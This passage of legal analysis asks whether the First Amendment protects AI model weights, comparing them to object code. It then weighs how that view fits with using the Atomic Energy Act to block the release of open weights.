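Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only machines read. In a 1990s case about encryption software, a federal appeals court did not extend to object code the protection it gave to code that programmers read and discuss. Judges have also let the government regulate software based on what it does. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop the release of a model more easily than it stopped a magazine article.

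That conclusion fits awkwardly with using the Atomic Energy Act against open weights. To win under section 2274, the government would have to show that the weights contain nuclear information and that publishing them communicates it to others. To avoid the First Amendment, it would also have to argue that the same weights are only instructions to a machine and express nothing. A judge could accept both arguments by treating the weights as a tool that happens to reveal secrets. But the government would be objecting to what people could learn from the weights, which is the usual sign that a restriction is aimed at speech. The developer could then claim the same protection against prior restraint that *The Progressive* claimed.
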